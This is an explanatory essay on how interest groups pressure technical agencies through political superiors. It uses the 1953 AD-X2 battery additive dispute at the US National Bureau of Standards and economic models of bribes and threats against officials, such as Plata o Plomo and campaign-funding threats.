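# Capture by threat: how interest groups influence technical agencies through the politicians above them

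## Technical agencies and the politicians above them

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Its familiar form is a close relationship between a company and its regulator, built through jobs, favors or long acquaintance. An interest group can also appeal to the legislators or executive officials who control the agency's money, powers and leadership, so that the agency has to consider what they might do to it. Agencies that produce test results, statistics or technical standards are especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. The fight over a battery additive called AD-X2, which reached a crisis in 1953, is an early and unusually well-documented American case.

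### The AD-X2 affair

The agency was the National Bureau of Standards, a laboratory in the US Department of Commerce that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The US AI Safety Institute became a unit of NIST seventy years after the affair. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, the bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and never found one that helped. In 1931 the bureau published a circular that condemned them as a class without naming any brand.

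Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, began selling his own battery additive in the late 1940s. A lead-acid battery left discharged for a long time forms hard crystals of lead sulfate on its plates and becomes difficult to charge. Ritchie claimed that his powder prevented this and could revive dead batteries. Bureau chemists found that it consisted of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, better known as Epsom and Glauber's salts, with some water and trace impurities. Many customers still insisted that it worked. According to Martin (2025), a historian of science, the bureau's scientists attributed this to the directions, which told users to clean the posts, top up the fluid and charge slowly. Those steps can improve a weak battery without any powder. Testimonials therefore proved little unless someone had treated half of a set of batteries and left the other half untreated.

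The bureau made that comparison repeatedly, mostly for the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, and the Post Office, which polices mail fraud. It took the most care in 1952, when its new director, the physicist Allen Astin, agreed to use a procedure that Ritchie supplied, with some negotiated changes. Only Astin knew which batteries contained AD-X2. A panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie replied that the bureau had departed from his instructions on when to add water.

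The bureau published a new circular in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 within the year. So he had his distributors write to their senators, and between July and December 1951 twenty-eight senators and one congressman wrote to the bureau, some of them more than once. In 1952 he moved to Washington and won over Blake O'Connor, a staff member of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business. O'Connor arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests, and the committee released the results that December with commentary by a chemist who had worked for Ritchie. The chemist called the results proof that the product was valuable, but the MIT report itself contained no conclusion about commercial value. When the bureau repeated the work, it could reproduce only one of eight reported effects, smaller gas bubbles during charging,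 and only in acid as dilute as that of a nearly dead battery.

None of this changed the bureau's position, and on February 24, 1953, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent." But a new administration had taken office in January. Ritchie and his distributors had started writing to Sinclair Weeks as soon as they learned he would be President Eisenhower's secretary of commerce. Weeks was already sympathetic because he had been a director of a company that believed AD-X2 had revived one of its expensive batteries. He asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate, and Ritchie worked closely with Sheaffer.

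On February 27 the postmaster general suspended the three-day-old fraud order at the request of Weeks and the Senate committee's chairman, Edward Thye. On March 4 Sheaffer forbade the bureau to give the public any information on battery additives. On March 24 he told Astin that the secretary wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough, because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place," and he promised to withdraw its circular.

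The dismissal backfired. Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, formed a committee to investigate it, and nearly 400 of the bureau's staff said they would leave with Astin, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). The bureau also developed fuzes and guided missiles for the military, and its associate director for ordnance warned that those divisions could become useless in less than a year. Weeks also needed respected scientists to review the bureau, but Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to form a committee on the additive unless Astin stayed on at least temporarily. Weeks agreed to that condition on April 17, one day before the resignation was to take effect.

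So the Academy's review influenced the outcome before its findings were out. Weeks announced Astin's permanent reinstatement in late August, and the Academy committee did not report on the additive until October 30. Weeks acted on the unanimous advice of the bureau's Visiting Committee, a statutory panel of outside scientists. He also had early findings from a separate panel on the bureau's functions, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy committee found the bureau's tests "excellent" and the material "without merit." The committee also advised the bureau to run no more tests of AD-X2, and the scientific dispute ended.

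Ritchie still did well out of the affair. The Post Office canceled its fraud order on August 20, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against him, after a hearing examiner had found that user testimony offset the laboratory evidence. APS News notes that Weeks never publicly conceded that the bureau had been right about the product. NIST's history contains no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on distributing the additive publications. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), the bureau's account of its tests, has a restriction on its cover and a stamp approving it for public release in October 2015. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory for scientists, which seems right about who ran the bureau, though they mostly lost on what the public could read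 about AD-X2.

### Two routes to a lenient agency

An interest group is any organized party with a stake in what an agency does, in this case one small manufacturer and its distributors. A technical agency is a public body that produces expert findings, tests, statistics or standards. It need not regulate anybody; Astin insisted to the senators that the bureau only found facts, while other agencies acted on them. A political superior, which economists call the principal, is a legislator, committee, minister or president with formal power over the agency. Weeks and Eisenhower clearly qualify. The Senate small business committee barely does, since it had no legislative jurisdiction and got its results by holding hearings and lobbying people who did have power.

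Politicians can put pressure on an agency beneath them in three ways, through its budget, its mandate (what it may do and publish) and its leadership. Weeks and Sheaffer used the last two, removing the director and forbidding him to publish. The budget's part was smaller and less clear. In September 1953 about 2,000 of the bureau's staff moved to military laboratories. NIST's history attributes some of this to the affair, but it is hard to call the transfer a punishment, because Kelly's panel had recommended it on the grounds that weapons work was crowding out everything else.

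An interest group can try to influence an agency directly. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give some recent American examples that look like this: financial regulators whose staff moved back and forth between Washington and Wall Street, and a telecommunications commissioner who left for a senior job at a company she had regulated. Direct influence can also occur without payment. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, describes social and psychological processes, such as closeness and shared identity, that bias what regulators believe.

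In the AD-X2 affair, Ritchie tried this route himself from 1948, when his consultant, a well-known chemist, argued the merits of the powder in letters to the head of the bureau's battery section. The exchange had turned testy by the end of that year, and neither man persuaded the other. Ritchie's supporters accused the bureau of being under the influence of his competitors, and one argued that its long association with battery manufacturers had left its scientists psychologically incapable of giving AD-X2 a fair trial. They had some reason for suspicion. A battery manufacturers' association had asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against Ritchie, and the bureau had departed from its usual policy by letting the National Better Business Bureau, a private body funded by businesses, publish the bureau's results with the brand name included. The blind test is the best answer to the charge,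 because a scientist who does not know which batteries contain the powder cannot favor the untreated ones.

On the political route, an interest group gets a political superior to put pressure on the agency, so it does not have to persuade the agency's experts. Weeks told the senators that he was not a man of science and did not wish to enter into a technical discussion. He could remove the director without refuting the agency's measurements. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó 2006) treats coercive pressure as a separate channel from lobbying with information and from the revolving door between agency and industry. The phrase "capture by threat" comes from *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella 2003), a formal study of interest groups that harass policy makers until even honest and able ones may adopt bad policies. Here it means influence that an interest group gains because an official or an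 agency expects to be punished for acting against it, either by the group itself or by a political superior at the group's urging.

Technical agencies are poorly placed to resist this, partly because of how their work distributes gains and losses. Kiesling, in *What is Regulatory Capture?*, cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson on "client politics," in which one small interest collects the benefits of a program while everyone else shares the costs. An unfavorable test result instead concentrates the losses and spreads the gains. The manufacturer of AD-X2 stood to lose his business, while each motorist stood to save the price of a packet. The manufacturer therefore had a strong reason to organize, and the June 1953 hearings reflected this. Besides the three principal witnesses, twelve people testified, and eleven of them supported the additive.

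The risk is also out of proportion to the work that causes it. In 1952 the bureau spent about $25,000 on tests for regulatory agencies, or 0.05 percent of its budget, which implies a total budget of about $50 million. Those tests led to the director's temporary removal and endangered the weapons program. A manager who considered only the budget would have dropped the tests years earlier.

Technical agencies also differ in their legal protection. The bureau had a founding statute and a Visiting Committee that reported to the secretary by law, but its director still served at the president's pleasure. Many expert units have much less protection. They exist by order of a department head, with no statute or revenue of their own, so a superior can shrink or redirect them by memorandum. Astin survived as director mainly because hundreds of his staff had better-paid offers from industry and the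 military could not spare them. A small office without that leverage would probably have lost its director and kept quiet.

### Capture, override and the right to direct

Political override is a decision by political superiors that replaces or suppresses an agency's expert judgment, whether or not an interest group asked for it. It may reflect an election result, an ideology or a rivalry inside government. An override counts as capture only if an interest group sought it and gained from it, so a windfall from a decision that a firm never asked for is not capture. This test follows Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. As quoted in Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the definition requires that the shift away from the public interest come about through the intent and action of the industry itself.

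Such evidence is easy to overrate. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because such a body would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, not what the commission did.

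The evidence on AD-X2 is much stronger. Ritchie wrote the petition that Weeks and Thye supported against the fraud order, and he took part in the investigation that led to Astin's dismissal. He got his mail back, and the circular that had hurt his sales went out of circulation. Weeks may well have believed everything Ritchie told him, but the intervention still meets both parts of the test. According to Martin's *Acid Test*, Weeks regarded the bureau's verdict as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership there.

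The test does not show whether the superior would have done the same without prompting. In this case, Weeks probably would not have asked Astin to resign without Ritchie's campaign. Weeks cut more than 1,300 Commerce employees to save money when he arrived, and Astin could have been one more, but no earlier administration had asked a director of the bureau to resign, and Sheaffer, who recommended the dismissal, based it on the bureau's handling of AD-X2. Carpenter, in an essay on ProMarket, treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong, and this case belongs toward the weak end. The threat failed with the scientists, since the bureau never altered a finding, and Ritchie's gains came from the Post Office and the Commerce Department.

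Weeks's position also had some merit. His party had just won the White House and both houses of Congress on a pro-business platform, and he considered the bureau his responsibility. Someone voters can remove has to be able to set a laboratory's priorities, choose its director and set its budget. He was also right about the bureau's power. A mistaken report could lead to a fraud order that a small firm had no means to fight, and NIST's own historian judges that part of his testimony largely accurate. Kelly's panel later recommended that the secretary share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests.

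Legitimate direction and suppression can help the same firm in the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart. Ritchie would have been equally content with a secretary who told the bureau to stop testing consumer goods and with one who told it to hide the results it already had. For such cases, Carpenter suggests taking the statute as the measure of the public interest and looking for policy that serves an industry at the expense of what the legislature intended. By Astin's account, the law that set up the bureau authorized it to publish material of interest to the general public, so withdrawing the circular went against the bureau's legal purpose in a way that giving up product tests did not.

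## Models of an interest group that threatens an official

Astin faced a threat, but for a long time economic models of political influence left out threats. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, describe the policymaker in the standard models as an auctioneer. Interest groups always bid with something the policymaker wants, such as a bribe or a campaign contribution. The policymaker can reject every bid, and so cannot end up worse off than if no one had bid. Such models therefore cannot account for politicians' complaints about smear campaigns or harassing lawsuits.

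Older writers took it for granted that interest groups used threats. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a member of parliament who thwarted the monopolists could expect abuse, insults and sometimes real danger. Jeremy Bentham wrote a chapter comparing bribery with "terrorism," his word for influence through pain. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella brought threats back in three papers, two of them written with Pedro Dal Bó. Di Tella told ProMarket that the formal step was small, because they only had to put a negative sign on a threat where earlier models had put a positive sign on a bribe. He got the idea from watching regulators take on powerful interests and suffer personally for it. He also knew honest people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation, which the older theory could not explain.

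### Honest officials who choose bad policies

The 2003 model by Dal Bó and Di Tella assumes that every politician is honest and leaves out bribes. A random "state of nature" sets the circumstances in which the policymaker chooses a policy. Without an interest group, her wish to be reelected is enough to make her choose the good policy in every state. A "nasty" group can harass her for choosing it, and she then chooses it in only some states. The harassment may be a rumor, a lawsuit, physical violence or a threat to fund her opponent. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, by Chamon and Kaplan, treats that last threat as a substitute for actual donations.

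Suppose that choosing the good policy improves an official's election prospects by an amount worth 12 to her in a crisis, when voters are paying attention, and 4 in a quiet year. Without an interest group, she chooses it in both. Now a group threatens to harass her if she chooses it, which would hurt her by 6 on the same scale. She defies the group in the crisis, because 12 is more than 6, and gives in during the quiet year. Her honesty and ability are the same in both years, but an outsider who saw only the quiet year would probably call her corrupt or inept. A reform that everyone knew to be necessary might therefore have to wait for a crisis.

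The public can respond by making harassment more expensive for the group, for instance through stricter libel laws. It can also get better policy by giving officeholders rents at its own expense, meaning benefits beyond what it would take to get them to do the job. Rents make office more worth keeping, which raises the electoral reward for good policy. In the example, raising that reward from 4 to 7 in the quiet year would let the official withstand a threat of 6.

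Dal Bó and Di Tella use this result to explain why political parties exist. They compare a party to the supervisor in economic models of hierarchy, whom an owner pays to watch a worker. The supervisor must earn enough to have no reason to collude with the worker. One plausible reading is that a party holds office for longer than any one politician, so it has more to lose from giving in and more reason to stand by a member under attack. But Di Tella said that in the cases behind the model, parties often left individual reformers to bear the consequences of the attacks.

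Voters may also benefit from electing "strong" leaders and ignoring bad press about a politician's private life, because a scandal that changes no votes is useless as a threat. But voters who ignore such press will sometimes dismiss a true report that they should have acted on.

### A bribe and a punishment in one offer

The title of *Plata o Plomo?* is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the question that Colombian drug cartels put to judges and officials. In the paper's model, an official controls resources that he could redirect to an interest group. Yielding has a drawback for him, which may be a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of getting caught. The group makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines a bribe for yielding with a punishment for refusing.

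An official who yields receives his wage plus the bribe, minus the cost of yielding. If he refuses, he receives his wage minus the punishment. The wage appears on both sides and cancels out, so he yields if

bribe ≥ cost of yielding − punishment.

Suppose an official loses 10 by yielding to an interest group. A group that can only bribe must pay him 10, which leaves him as well off as before. If the group can also threaten a certain punishment of 6, a bribe of 4 is enough. Yielding then leaves him 6 worse off than if the group did not exist, and so does refusing. If the punishment is 12, the group need not pay him anything, because he would lose 10 by yielding and 12 by refusing. The punishment also has to be likely. If he thinks there is an even chance that the group will carry it out, a punishment of 12 counts as only 6 in his decision, and the group must again pay him 4.

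The economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with what they get out of it. This arithmetic suggests one possible answer, which is that officials may accept small payments because they are under threat. If so, a small payment is poor evidence of small influence. Other models also explain why favors are cheap, so a low price alone does not prove that anyone made a threat.

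The group does not know whether an official can yield. Some cannot, because they are incorruptible or because a superior or a journalist is watching. The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts its offer, and carries out the punishment only if the official refuses. It spends nothing on a threat that works, so threats are attractive when it expects most officials to give in.

The sizes of the bribe and the threatened punishment depend on what each costs the group to deliver. Dal Bó and colleagues (2006) assume that the first small amount of either is almost free and that each further increase costs more than the last, so a group that acts at all uses both. The table below applies their formulas to the same official. It assumes that half of all officials cannot yield and that delivering a bribe or a punishment costs the group half the square of its size, so a bribe of 10 costs 50.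 The last column gives the smallest favor that makes the attempt worthwhile.

| What the group can use | Punishment | Bribe | Official's loss | Smallest favor worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Bribes and threats | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Threats at a quarter of the cost | 8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Bribes at a quarter of the cost | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A group that can make threats needs only half the stake to make acting worthwhile, so more groups try to influence officials. When threats become cheaper, the groups already active threaten more and pay less, and groups with smaller stakes join them. Cheaper bribes have a mixed effect on officials. An official who faced a group with a stake above 25 now loses 2 instead of 5. But groups with stakes between 10 and 25, which used to leave officials alone, now make offers too, and the officials they target lose 2 instead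 of nothing.

A group that can choose the size of its threat would never choose 12 here, because a threat of 10 already reduces the bribe to zero. But some punishments, such as dismissal, have a fixed size.

### Who takes office

Giving in to the group does only limited direct damage in this model, since the favor moves resources from the public to the group. The larger damage is that the threat discourages able people from applying for office. Each person's ability equals what he or she could earn in the private sector. People apply if they expect to do at least as well in office, and the government hires the most able applicant. With a public wage of 100 and no interest group, the official has an ability of 100. If the group is active and threatens a punishment of 5, office is worth only 95 whether the official yields or not, so nobody with an ability above 95 applies. With a punishment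 of 8, nobody with an ability above 92 applies.

Economists had previously worried that the chance to collect bribes would draw talented people out of productive private work and into government. When a group can also threaten punishment, bribery deters them instead, because the bribe no longer fully compensates an official for yielding. Giving officials more resources to distribute can also make office less attractive, since groups that had not found them worth threatening may begin to do so. The government could raise the wage to compensate, but any given wage would attract a less able official than it would without the threats, and compensating people for the risk of violence could be very expensive.

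Officials can leave quickly when threatened. In 2002, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 of the 1,098 mayors in one region. Two months later, it had killed two of them, and 222 had resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues (2006) also show how such a decline can reinforce itself. If law enforcement today depends on the quality of past officials, poor officials make threats easier to carry out, which drives away better successors. A country that falls below a certain level slides toward having no effective law enforcement, while one that starts above it settles at a stable, higher level. A temporary crackdown could therefore, in principle, bring a lasting improvement if it raised the country above that level.

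Argentina's central bank in 2002 is the closest example in the paper to a technical agency. Banks that disliked its decisions could easily sue its supervisors personally in a weak court system. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity, partly because he was having trouble attracting distinguished professionals to the board, and he resigned when Congress refused. In a model with bribes alone, immunity protects only corrupt officials, but when groups can also use the courts as a threat, it protects honest ones too. Immunity therefore makes officials harder to capture where courts are bad at telling real charges from invented ones, and easier to capture where courts are good at it.

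The account of entry measures ability by private earnings, assumes the government observes it perfectly, and leaves out people who would take a public job because they believe in it. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) offers some evidence on the wider theory from Italian towns, using a law that sets the pay of local executives by population. Mayors of towns with just over 5,000 residents earned €2,511 a month, compared with €1,953 just below that threshold, and the other members of the executive earned about three times as much as their counterparts in the smaller towns. Towns just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to pay.

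The better-paid executives ran cleaner procurement. For example, they invited more firms to bid, and their contractors subcontracted less of the work. Subcontracting is a common way to settle corrupt deals in Italy. Criminal groups were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to attack these executives in retaliation, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). Town councilors, who got no raise at the line, faced no significant increase in attacks. The version Pulejo and Querubín (2025) published under the same title adds that the effects of the higher pay subsided after three years.

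These results support the idea that groups switch between bribes and violence, but they do not fit the basic model's treatment of wages well. In that model, the wage affects who applies for office but not what an official decides. In Italy, mayors on the two sides of the line did not differ noticeably on any of sixteen recorded characteristics, but the same mayors behaved better after their pay went up. The extended model that Dal Bó and colleagues use to study immunity fits better, because officials caught taking bribes lose their wage in it. Higher pay then gives officials more to lose by yielding, and the group responds with a larger bribe and a harsher threat. The Italian data do not directly test whether threats keep able people out of office. Higher pay and greater danger may have offset each other for potential candidates.

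Counts of attacks, such as the Italian figures, can also miss threats that succeeded, because the criminals attacked officials who were refusing them. A town where nobody attacks the mayor may have no criminals, or its mayor may be doing what they want.

### Why a group would carry out a costly threat

The models so far assume that the group will carry out its threat. But once an official has refused a favor, a smear campaign costs the group money without winning the favor. A group that cared only about the case at hand would not carry out the threat, and an official who understood this would ignore it.

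*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) uses repeated dealings to explain why a group would carry out its threats. The group meets a series of officials, each of whom can see how it treated the earlier ones. Officials think the group might be "tough," which means that it punishes every refusal, even when it loses by doing so. It may instead be "weak" and punish only when it gains by doing so. A weak group has a reason to imitate a tough one, because later officials who fear it will accept smaller bribes.

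Two officials are enough to show this. Suppose again that each official loses 10 by yielding and would lose 12 if punished, and that half of all officials refuse every offer. The group loses 2 if it carries out the punishment. At the start, officials think there is a one-in-six chance that the group is tough.

Nobody comes after the second official, so a weak group has no reason to punish him, and he fears punishment only as far as he believes the group is tough. If the group let an earlier refusal go, he knows that it is weak and demands the full 10. If it punished the refusal, the chance that it is tough rises to one in three. He then expects to lose a third of the punishment of 12, or 4, by refusing, so he accepts 6. Punishing the first official therefore saves the group 4 on the second. But half the time the second official refuses everything and the group saves nothing, so the expected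 saving is 2, which equals the cost of the punishment.

A weak group is thus indifferent between punishing the first official and letting him go, and in equilibrium it punishes two refusals out of five. A tough group punishes every refusal. Averaged over both types of group, the first official faces even odds of punishment if he refuses. His expected loss from refusing is therefore 6, half the punishment of 12. He would lose only 4 by yielding, so he yields, even though the group is probably bluffing.

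The result holds with as few as two officials and with any suspicion that the group is tough. In the best-known earlier model of reputation, by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, an established firm tries to scare off competitors. Each competitor either enters the market or stays out, so a firm with little reputation and few competitors to face gains nothing from trying. A bribe can fall by any amount, so even a slight fear of the group lets it pay slightly less. When more officials are still to come, a weak group has more to gain from its reputation and may punish every early refusal. In the paper's ten-official example, it would punish a refusal by any of the first six.

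If officials regard the punishment as certain and worse than yielding, they can even end up paying the group instead of being paid. An official who would lose 12 by refusing and 10 by yielding would grant the favor and pay the group 2 as well. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that, at least formally, lobbies and mafias differ only in degree. They also expect reputation to have a market value, so a group would pay extra for a lobbyist with known contacts in the press or the courts.

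The paper applies the same reasoning to Thomas Maloney, a Chicago judge who took bribes from defendants. Two men he had sentenced to death, who had paid him nothing, argued that he had a reason to be harsh with people like them. Richard Posner, an appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, replied that an incentive to favor the prosecution did not mean that Maloney had acted on it. Dal Bó and colleagues claim that their model settles the dispute, but it shows only that harshness toward defendants who did not pay could have been profitable, even for a judge with a short career ahead of him. They acknowledge that their game may have other equilibria, and in any case only Maloney's sentencing record could show what he did. Their practical advice, to review the past trials of judges who took bribes, is still sensible.

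### When the target is an agency

In these models, the group that wants the favor also punishes the official. An interest group that threatens an agency through a politician has to get the politician to act, which weakens the threat. If the agency believes that the group has a 50% chance of enlisting a political superior, and that the superior then has a 50% chance of following through, a punishment of 12 has an expected value of only 3.

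A politician, however, may need less of a motive to carry out the threat, because cutting a budget saves money and a dismissal creates a vacancy for an ally. Dal Bó and colleagues (2006) mention this possibility for private groups, which may hope that a "better disposed" official will replace the one they drive out. A politician who gains from the punishment itself does not need a reputation to make the threat believable. He will often have one anyway, because he oversees several agencies and all of them will hear about a dismissal at one. Weeks seems to have expected Astin's removal to do him little harm, and he gave way once the scientists had made it damaging.

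The harm also falls on people other than the official. An agency head who does not mind losing the job may still give in to protect the staff, or to avoid being replaced by someone who would undo the agency's work. *Plata o Plomo?* covers officials who yield for political reasons like these. Such threats work best on people who care about their agency's work, so hiring dedicated public servants does not solve the problem.

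Bribes matter less here because an agency as a whole has little use for them. The threat alone must therefore outweigh the harm the agency would suffer by yielding, which depends largely on what the group is asking for. Falsifying a result could end a scientist's career, while not starting a test, or not publishing one that no law requires, does very little harm and leaves no trace. Agencies under threat can therefore be expected to change what they work on long before they falsify findings. The Bureau of Standards fits this pattern, since it never altered a finding on AD-X2 but eventually stopped testing commercial products.

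The model also fits American rulemaking. *Influence by Intimidation* (2022), by Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese, argues that lobbying can work by showing a regulator that a firm has the means and the commitment to punish it later. *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that the punishment would come through Congress, the White House or the courts, which can constrain or overturn what the regulator does. The study covers proposals from 69 federal agencies between 2008 and 2014. When business lobbying of an agency rose by one standard deviation, the agency proposed about 25 percent fewer rules. Agencies also withdrew rules they had already published, and withdrawal was almost certain if the firms objecting to a proposal had spent heavily on lobbying the agency beforehand.

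These findings are correlations, and lobbyists may simply have persuaded some agencies that a rule was a bad idea. But firms presumably lobby hardest when they expect new rules, which should make proposals rise with lobbying, so the drop in proposals is harder to dismiss. The Regulatory Review adds that older lobbying had less influence. This is easier to explain if lobbying shows the agency how willing a firm currently is to fight, since a good technical argument should stay persuasive for longer. However, the agencies in the study write binding rules, and a laboratory that only publishes measurements may respond differently.

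Regulators may also worry about their careers. Dal Bó and colleagues (2005) cite a study by the economist Clare Leaver of the officials who regulate electricity prices in the American states. Regulated firms can hurt these officials by releasing information that damages their chances of future employment. Officials with shorter terms, who would need another job sooner, reviewed the companies' profits less often, and households paid more for power.

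The reasoning about who takes office also applies to an agency's staff. Scientists often have better-paid job offers elsewhere, and repeated threats should drive out those with the best offers first. Those who remain may do weaker work, which would make the agency easier to discredit next time.

The 2003 model's conclusion that the public benefits from anything that makes punishment harder does not carry over at all to political superiors. It holds in the model because the group has no right to punish anybody and the policy it opposes is assumed to be good. A political superior has that right, and sometimes the agency is wrong. Protection that stops a minister from dismissing a director for a test result will also make it harder for a minister to replace a bad director.

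## How interest groups get politicians to act against an agency

An interest group must spend resources to get a politician to act against an agency, or to seem likely to, though sometimes much less than the pressure is worth to the group.

### From the company to the committee

Spiller (1990), in *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators*, modeled a regulator as the agent of two principals with different aims, Congress and the regulated industry. Congress can reward the regulator through pay and budgets, and the industry can offer a job later on. Neither controls the regulator completely, because each has to take account of what the other offers. A legislature may prefer to tolerate the industry's offers if it can take a share of the proceeds, for instance by paying regulators less.

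In Spiller's setup the industry deals with the regulator directly. A made-up example shows why it might go to Congress instead. Suppose Congress rewards the regulator for a strict ruling, and the reward is worth 6 to her. The industry must offer her more than 6 to get a lenient ruling. If it persuades the responsible committee to lose interest, a very small offer will do. If it turns the committee against strict rulings, it need not offer her anything, and she may never meet its lobbyists. Going to Congress is then cheaper if turning the committee costs less than 6.

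A complaint can often get a committee's attention because committees do little monitoring of their own. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that legislators choose to work this way for good reasons. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine samples of an agency's work for problems on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups find problems and complain, and they step in when somebody does. Responding to complaints keeps legislators from spending time on decisions that bother nobody and leads them to constituents who will be grateful for help. The people who complain also do most of the work of finding the problem.

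This system lets the people who complain decide which agency decisions legislators look at. In the AD-X2 affair, the senators were responding to Ritchie's distributors, while motorists who had been spared a useless purchase had no reason to write. A company will complain whether an agency harmed it by making a mistake or by doing its job well, and a busy legislator can't easily tell which happened. Either way, answering the letters takes up the agency's time.

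Legislators may not act on a complaint about an agency. The political scientists Hall and Miler point out that contesting an agency's decision takes a lot of effort, and that legislators have little capacity for the work and get little reward for it. They argue that legislators do it anyway because lobbyists "subsidize" them, supplying expertise and doing much of the work for legislators who already agree with the group. An interest group with allies on the right committee can therefore get them to act without changing anyone's mind, by making one agency decision easier to fight than the many others they might also dislike.

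Whether the political route is easier than the direct one depends partly on the agency. Ritchie never got the bureau to change a finding, so he had little choice. The political route also suits a group that already has a lobbying office or a campaign fund, because it can use either one against several agencies in turn. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, a study of American electric utilities, suggests that timing matters too, because regulators far from reappointment are less sensitive to pressure from elected politicians, which gives groups less reason to go to the politicians. The direct route is probably easier where an agency's staff hope to work in the industry, or where a question is so obscure that no politician would gain by raising it.

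### Threatening to fund the opponent

A group that lacks allies on a committee has to give politicians a reason to help. Campaign money is the obvious one, though Tullock observed that groups give surprisingly little. The American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal protection in 1998 and contributed a total of $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) collected similar cases and suggested that donors give largely because they enjoy taking part in politics, and that the money buys little.

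Chamon and Kaplan offer a different explanation, which they compare to an iceberg. In older models, a group's offer to a candidate depends only on what that candidate does. In theirs, the group can also give money to her opponent if she refuses to support its policy. Suppose two candidates are in a close race and a group can give each of them at most $10,000. Voters dislike the policy the group wants, so a candidate loses some votes by supporting it. If she refuses while her opponent accepts, she keeps those votes, but the group spends $10,000 on her opponent. She will therefore support the policy if it loses her fewer votes than $10,000 would win her opponent. The same is true of her opponent, so the group can get both to support the policy without spending anything.

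The group does spend money when one candidate is much stronger, because a policy she supports is more likely to become law. In one of the paper's examples, the group gives the favorite $2,000, the only payment that appears in the public record, and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. She then supports the policy as much as she would have for a $12,000 gift with no threat attached. If the weaker candidate refuses, the group will raise its gift to the favorite from $2,000 to $10,000, so she supports the policy as much as she would have for an $8,000 gift.

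For the sugar industry, the paper counts eleven political action committees (PACs, the organizations through which groups donate to candidates) that held at least $10,000 in reserve. Together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House member who defied them. Across all 435 House races, that adds up to $48 million in possible donations, forty times what the sugar PACs actually gave in those races. They could not have carried out every threat, because the industry's PACs had only about $800,000 in reserve, enough to punish about seven members at the full amount. The threat therefore depends on members being unable to coordinate a revolt, or on the group being able to raise more money quickly if they did.

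Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on donations in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. They treated PACs that gave each party between 25 and 75 percent of their money as special interests, which care about one policy and not about who wins. They treated more partisan PACs as general interests, such as labor or the gun lobby. According to the theory, a special interest should never give to both candidates in a race, because cutting both donations by the same amount would save money without changing the contest. Standard models predict an even split in very close races. In races where the winner got 51 percent or less of the vote, only 7.4 percent of special-interest money could have been cut this way, and in lopsided races only 0.5 percent could have been.

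The theory also predicts that special interests will give mainly to likely winners, while partisan groups will focus on close races, where money might decide who wins. Average contributions per candidate fit this prediction.

| Average received per candidate, in 2010 dollars | Winners with over 60% of the vote | Candidates with 40–60% | Candidates with 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From special-interest PACs | 182,243 | 132,810 | 138,486 |
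| From partisan PACs | 112,384 | 161,013 | 202,275 |

The average donations per race fit the model less well. Special interests gave about $266,000 in the average close race and $185,000 in the average lopsided one, because different groups backed different candidates when the outcome was uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, they would have relied on threats in close races instead of donating. Chamon and Kaplan reply that such donations still fit if groups care far more about the policy than voters do, and if donors were unsure beforehand who would win. That is possible, but it makes the prediction harder to test. The general pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that companies donate to likely winners because they want access to officeholders.

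There is little direct evidence of threats, as the paper acknowledges. Its best example is the tobacco industry, which gave 49 percent of its PAC money to Democrats in 1990. After Democrats supported a series of laws and lawsuits against the industry, their share fell to 33 percent in 1994 and 21 percent in 1998, while the total rose almost fourfold. Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco still gave mostly to candidates who were winning easily, so changing which party held the House doesn't seem to have been their main aim. The shift looks like punishment, but companies that simply preferred to fund politicians who supported them would also have moved their money.

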